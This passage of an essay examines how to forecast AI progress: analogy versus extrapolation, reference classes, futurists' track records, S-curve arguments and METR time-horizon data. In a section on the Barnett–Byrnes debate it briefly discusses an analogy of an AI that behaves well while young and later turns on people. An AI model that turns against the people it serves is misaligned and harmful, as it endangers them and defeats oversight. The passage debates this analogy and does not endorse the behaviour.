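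Experts who recalled two or more analogies were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who recalled only one. Experts did best when they recalled at least two and had either experienced the closest analogy themselves or were close to someone who had. They were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the rest. The 60 percent figure comes from only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict, so its margin of error is roughly 20 points either way. These experts may also have known more to begin with, or forecast more familiar kinds of conflict.

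General experience in the field didn't improve forecasts, and knowing a particular similar case well seems to have mattered more. Innovations Report's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study in which undergraduates were right 29 percent of the time, almost as often as the unaided experts. Experts with five or more years in the field did slightly worse than newer ones, and confident forecasts were right less often than hesitant ones (28 percent against 41).

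Experts also did worse when they overruled their own analogies. In 22 cases, an expert predicted a different outcome from the one their analogies suggested. These predictions were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent if the fixed rule had been applied to the same analogies.

Forecasting AI differs from the task Green and Armstrong gave their experts, which was to consider a short list of outcomes that did not specify timing. Most arguments about AI are about when and how suddenly it will advance. Strikes and takeovers are common enough for one person to have lived through several, but nobody has direct experience of building a machine that surpasses people at everything, so no forecaster of such a machine can fully qualify for the group that scored 60 percent. The experiment is better evidence about how to use analogies, and it suggests looking for several cases and following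 a rule chosen in advance.

### One analogy or many

Forecasters can stop looking for comparisons too early once they find a familiar one. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on the port of Milford Haven in Britain as the closest comparison and considered no others. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

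The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once asked his team how long it would take to design a school course. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced colleague on the team to recall similar projects. About 40 percent of those teams had given up, and none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's project took eight years. The colleague knew these facts about earlier projects when he made his first estimate, but had not thought to use them.

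Kahneman was asking for what forecasters call the outside view, a prediction based on the results of a whole reference class instead of the details of one case. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested it on private-equity investments in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. McKinsey describes an experiment in which private-equity investors first forecast a current deal step by step. Lovallo and colleagues found that using a reference class produced better results than using a few analogies the investor already had in mind.

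In their second test, they forecast film revenues with a method that uses many past cases but gives the similar ones more influence. One simple version is

forecast = sum of (similarity × outcome) ÷ sum of similarities

Suppose three earlier films earned $40 million, $60 million and $200 million, with similarity ratings of 9, 6 and 1. The closest film alone suggests $40 million, and a plain average suggests $100 million. The weighted forecast is

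(9 × 40 + 6 × 60 + 1 × 200) ÷ 16 = $57.5 million

The method that Lovallo and colleagues tested made better forecasts than regression, the usual statistical approach.

Green and Armstrong's results seem to conflict with this. They tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies that their experts had supplied, and each was right only 39 or 40 percent of the time, against 46 percent for the closest analogy alone. They tested only eight conflicts, so this difference could easily be chance. Another reason for it is that outcomes such as a strike and a settlement can't be averaged, whereas averaging film revenue forecasts partly cancels errors in opposite directions. Forecasts of when AI will reach some level can also be averaged, so they should gain more from combining cases. However, AI forecasters may have fewer than a dozen comparable cases, while investors and film studios have hundreds.

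### Futurists and their methods

Scoring old predictions is an easier way to test methods. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* (2022) began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and examined what each one relied on. All of them did badly, so Luu added several people he remembered as having done well.

| Forecaster | Main method, according to Luu | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku | Exponential progress in computers, biotechnology and quantum physics | 3% |
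| Ray Kurzweil | Trends that continue and accelerate | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon | Existing trends, with less exaggeration | 10% |
| Steve Yegge | Deep knowledge of the software industry | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan | Betting against other people's bad predictions | 100% |

Luu concludes that poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject and rarely examined their mistakes, while good ones knew their subject in detail. He admits the comparison is biased because he chose the successful forecasters from memory. Caplan got a perfect score partly because his predictions were very cautious.

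These scores depend heavily on the judge. Kurzweil's admirers cite a success rate of 86 percent for his predictions, but Luu scored the same list at 7 percent. The blog Cold Takes scored science fiction writers much more generously, judging that Isaac Asimov got about half of his long-range predictions right. Luu disputes that scoring too.

Kurzweil's errors show how extrapolation can fail. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would soon add more than one, so that people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. The actual gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. When he drew his curve for computing power, chip engineers already knew that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the same gains in speed, but he could not have inferred this from the curve's shape.

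Analogy also does poorly when the forecaster doesn't understand the mechanism. The designer Buckminster Fuller predicted that people would travel by radio, reasoning that atoms, like radio waves, have frequencies. The similarity is real but has no bearing on whether a person can be transmitted. None of these evaluations compares analogy with extrapolation on the same questions, so they can't show which is better. They do suggest that both methods work best when the forecaster knows what causes the outcome.

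### "All exponentials become S-curves"

People who doubt that AI will keep improving at its recent pace often say that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts like an exponential and then flattens. The claim sounds like a law of mathematics, but as a forecast it is an argument from analogy, and epidemics are the usual source. In the simplest model of an epidemic,

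growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − people infected ÷ population)

An epidemic slows down because it runs out of people to infect. When it has reached 1 percent of the population, its growth rate is only 1 percent lower than if growth were purely exponential, a difference nobody could detect in real data. At 50 percent, the growth rate has halved. Forecasters can therefore learn almost nothing from early case counts about where the curve will level off. Epidemiologists can still forecast that level because they know the size of the population. To use the analogy for AI, a forecaster has to identify what AI will run out of and how much of it is left.

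Airspeed is another common source of analogies. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes how three or four kinds of engine each improved, reached a limit and gave way to a better one. Progress stopped at about 3,500 kilometers per hour, when nobody was willing to pay for another kind. Someone who saw the first engine reach its limit and kept predicting that speeds would level off would have been wrong several times before being right.

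Alexander, writing in May 2026, accepts that AI's progress must slow at some point, but objects to people assuming that the slowdown is about to begin. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about growth in solar power. These examples are one-sided because they include no trend that slowed when forecasters expected. Luu found that the futurist Alvin Toffler had the opposite habit of declaring a trend important just before it ended.

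Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from understanding what drives the trend. If that is impossible, he would fall back on Lindy's Law, the rule he also applies to the wait for a new method. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, seven years before he wrote, so

chance that the trend ends within two years = 2 ÷ (7 + 2) = 22 percent

The answer depends on when the trend began. Starting from AlexNet in 2012 gives about 13 percent. Starting from the first reasoning models, which were 20 months old when he wrote, gives about 55 percent. Both dates are defensible, so forecasters who use the rule have to argue about when the trend began instead of when it will end.

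### The Wharton forecast

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) is Alexander's main example of a premature S-curve. It reanalyzed METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time. METR had found that these horizons were growing exponentially. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had passed on June 6, 2025.

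In a symmetrical S-curve, the inflection point is halfway to the ceiling. METR had estimated the time horizons of the leading models of that spring and summer at one and a half to two hours, so the fitted curve levels off at three to four hours.

The result depended on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimized the squared error in the time horizon itself, while METR had used its logarithm. GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was about two seconds, so misestimating it by a factor of a hundred adds less to their error than missing the newest model's horizon by ten minutes. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last year or so of data, which is too short a period to distinguish an S-curve from an exponential. It fitted those data far better than METR's exponential did, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because their curve was designed to minimize the same error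 used to compare the two.

They also proposed a more interesting model, which multiplies two S-curves:

time horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

They estimated that growth in base ability began to slow in November 2024 and that growth in reasoning ability would begin to slow in June 2026. On this account, progress looked exponential because the second technology took off as the first one faded, much as jets replaced propellers. Progress would level off without another breakthrough. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are.

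Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day the paper appeared, and that both models continued the exponential trend. METR's margin of error for Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos in March and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. The low ends of both ranges are above the ceiling of the simple S-curve.

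METR's original exponential trend was also too slow. With a doubling every seven months, a horizon of about three hours in November 2025 would have reached only four and a half hours by March.

The two-part model is harder to judge because it matched METR's projection until about July 2026, and METR's chart ended with Mythos in May. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so the tests had become too easy to measure the best models well. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no sign of the predicted slowdown through November. A near-identical version of the paper for the 2026 ICML conference nevertheless has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

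Better statistical analysis has not settled which growth curve is right. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute the exponential growth. Another analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted three growth curves. On average, the curves reach a horizon of one month between November 2027 and September 2028, and a horizon of 125 years between December 2029 and July 2032. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on a two-year forecast but a large effect on a five-year one.

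### Who forecast recent AI progress best

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July. AI experts underestimated progress less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months.

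Todd included his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that the four main sources of progress, including larger training runs and longer reasoning, would all keep working until 2028, and so far they have. But progress sped up, so the numbers he gave for a continuation of the trend were much too low. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

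Progress accelerated during the 18 months, which favored anyone who expected more than the trend. Company leaders could also see unreleased models, so their success may be due more to information than to method. These results therefore don't show that the most optimistic forecaster is usually the best.

Forecasters seem to have been reasonably accurate while the trend in AI was steady and too slow once it accelerated, as one would expect from people who extrapolate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a survey of AI experts with what had happened six years later and found their dates for 32 milestones about right overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of computer hacking. According to Planned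 Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher's forecasts for 2026 already looked too conservative after about a month.

### Whether to use analogies at all

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that people who debate the risks of AI should largely stop relying on analogies. He listed ten, including comparisons with an alien species, an octopus and an engineered virus. In his view, they give audiences the impression that someone has a detailed model of AI when nobody does. He also thinks people choose them selectively. Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, either of which may seem charming when young and then attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why a golden retriever would not be an equally valid comparison.

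Steven Byrnes answered that Barnett was blaming the analogies for the way people use them. He argued that AI resembles aliens in some ways and pets in others, so asking which it resembles more is pointless unless people say what they are trying to show. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and people accept the comparison even though a field can't be tied in a knot.

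They disagree less than it seems. A single chimpanzee that turns on people is enough to show that good behavior in a young animal does not guarantee good behavior later, and Barnett accepts the comparison for that purpose. The comparison can't show that AI is likely to turn on people, because golden retrievers stay gentle as adults. Estimating that probability would require knowing how many animals are like chimpanzees and how many are like golden retrievers.

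Avoiding analogies is also harder than it sounds. Barnett pictured a future in which AIs are "born directly into our society" and grow familiar with human ways. A reader objected that this implicitly compares AI to children, and that an explicit analogy would at least be easier to criticize. Barnett replied that he had labeled the passage a picture, not an argument. Another reader thought that comparing AI to aliens was safer than comparing it to something familiar, because the alien comparison reminds people how little they know. Barnett doubted this because the word "alien" makes many people think of Hollywood invaders.

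One commenter ranked analogies as weaker evidence than models and reference classes. On this view, an analogy and a reference class differ only in degree. A supposed reference class is just an analogy if an opponent can easily name an equally good class that supports the opposite prediction.

### Choosing a reference class

LawAI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI that people have used in public debate, and describes how the choice of analogy can decide a legal argument. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures, which suggests infringement. Critics of this description compared the generators to an inspector who measures artworks in great detail, which suggests fair use.

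Forecasters have similar freedom in choosing a reference class. Sempere estimated that 8 percent of the whole technologies in his sample had a large and robust discontinuity, while 32 percent of the trends AI Impacts studied had one. Both figures come from careful work, but a forecaster could cite only the first to argue that AI is unlikely to jump, or only the second to argue the opposite.

The best protection is to choose the cases, and the rule for turning them into a forecast, before seeing the result. A forecaster could state which feature is supposed to cause the outcome, then include every case with that feature, whatever happened in it. Taking cases from a list that someone else made for another purpose, as Sempere and Luu did at first, makes it harder to leave out those that don't fit. Green and Armstrong fixed their rule before testing it, so they could not have tried several and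 reported only the most accurate.

They also recommend that unbiased experts, or experts with opposing biases, help describe the case being forecast. For AI, a person who expects a sudden jump and one who doesn't could agree on a class before anyone counts the outcomes. If they can't agree, they could publish both classes and both answers, and the difference between the answers would show how much the forecast depends on the choice of class.

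Forecasters can also test a class on cases they didn't use to choose it, as Epoch AI did with its growth curves. They could test analogies the same way, by using each one to predict several past technologies from only the information available at the time. An analogy that worked for flight but failed for fusion would then lose credibility before anyone applied it to AI. This work is slow because forecasters have to reconstruct what people knew in 1894 or 1933, and they can easily let later knowledge influence their predictions.
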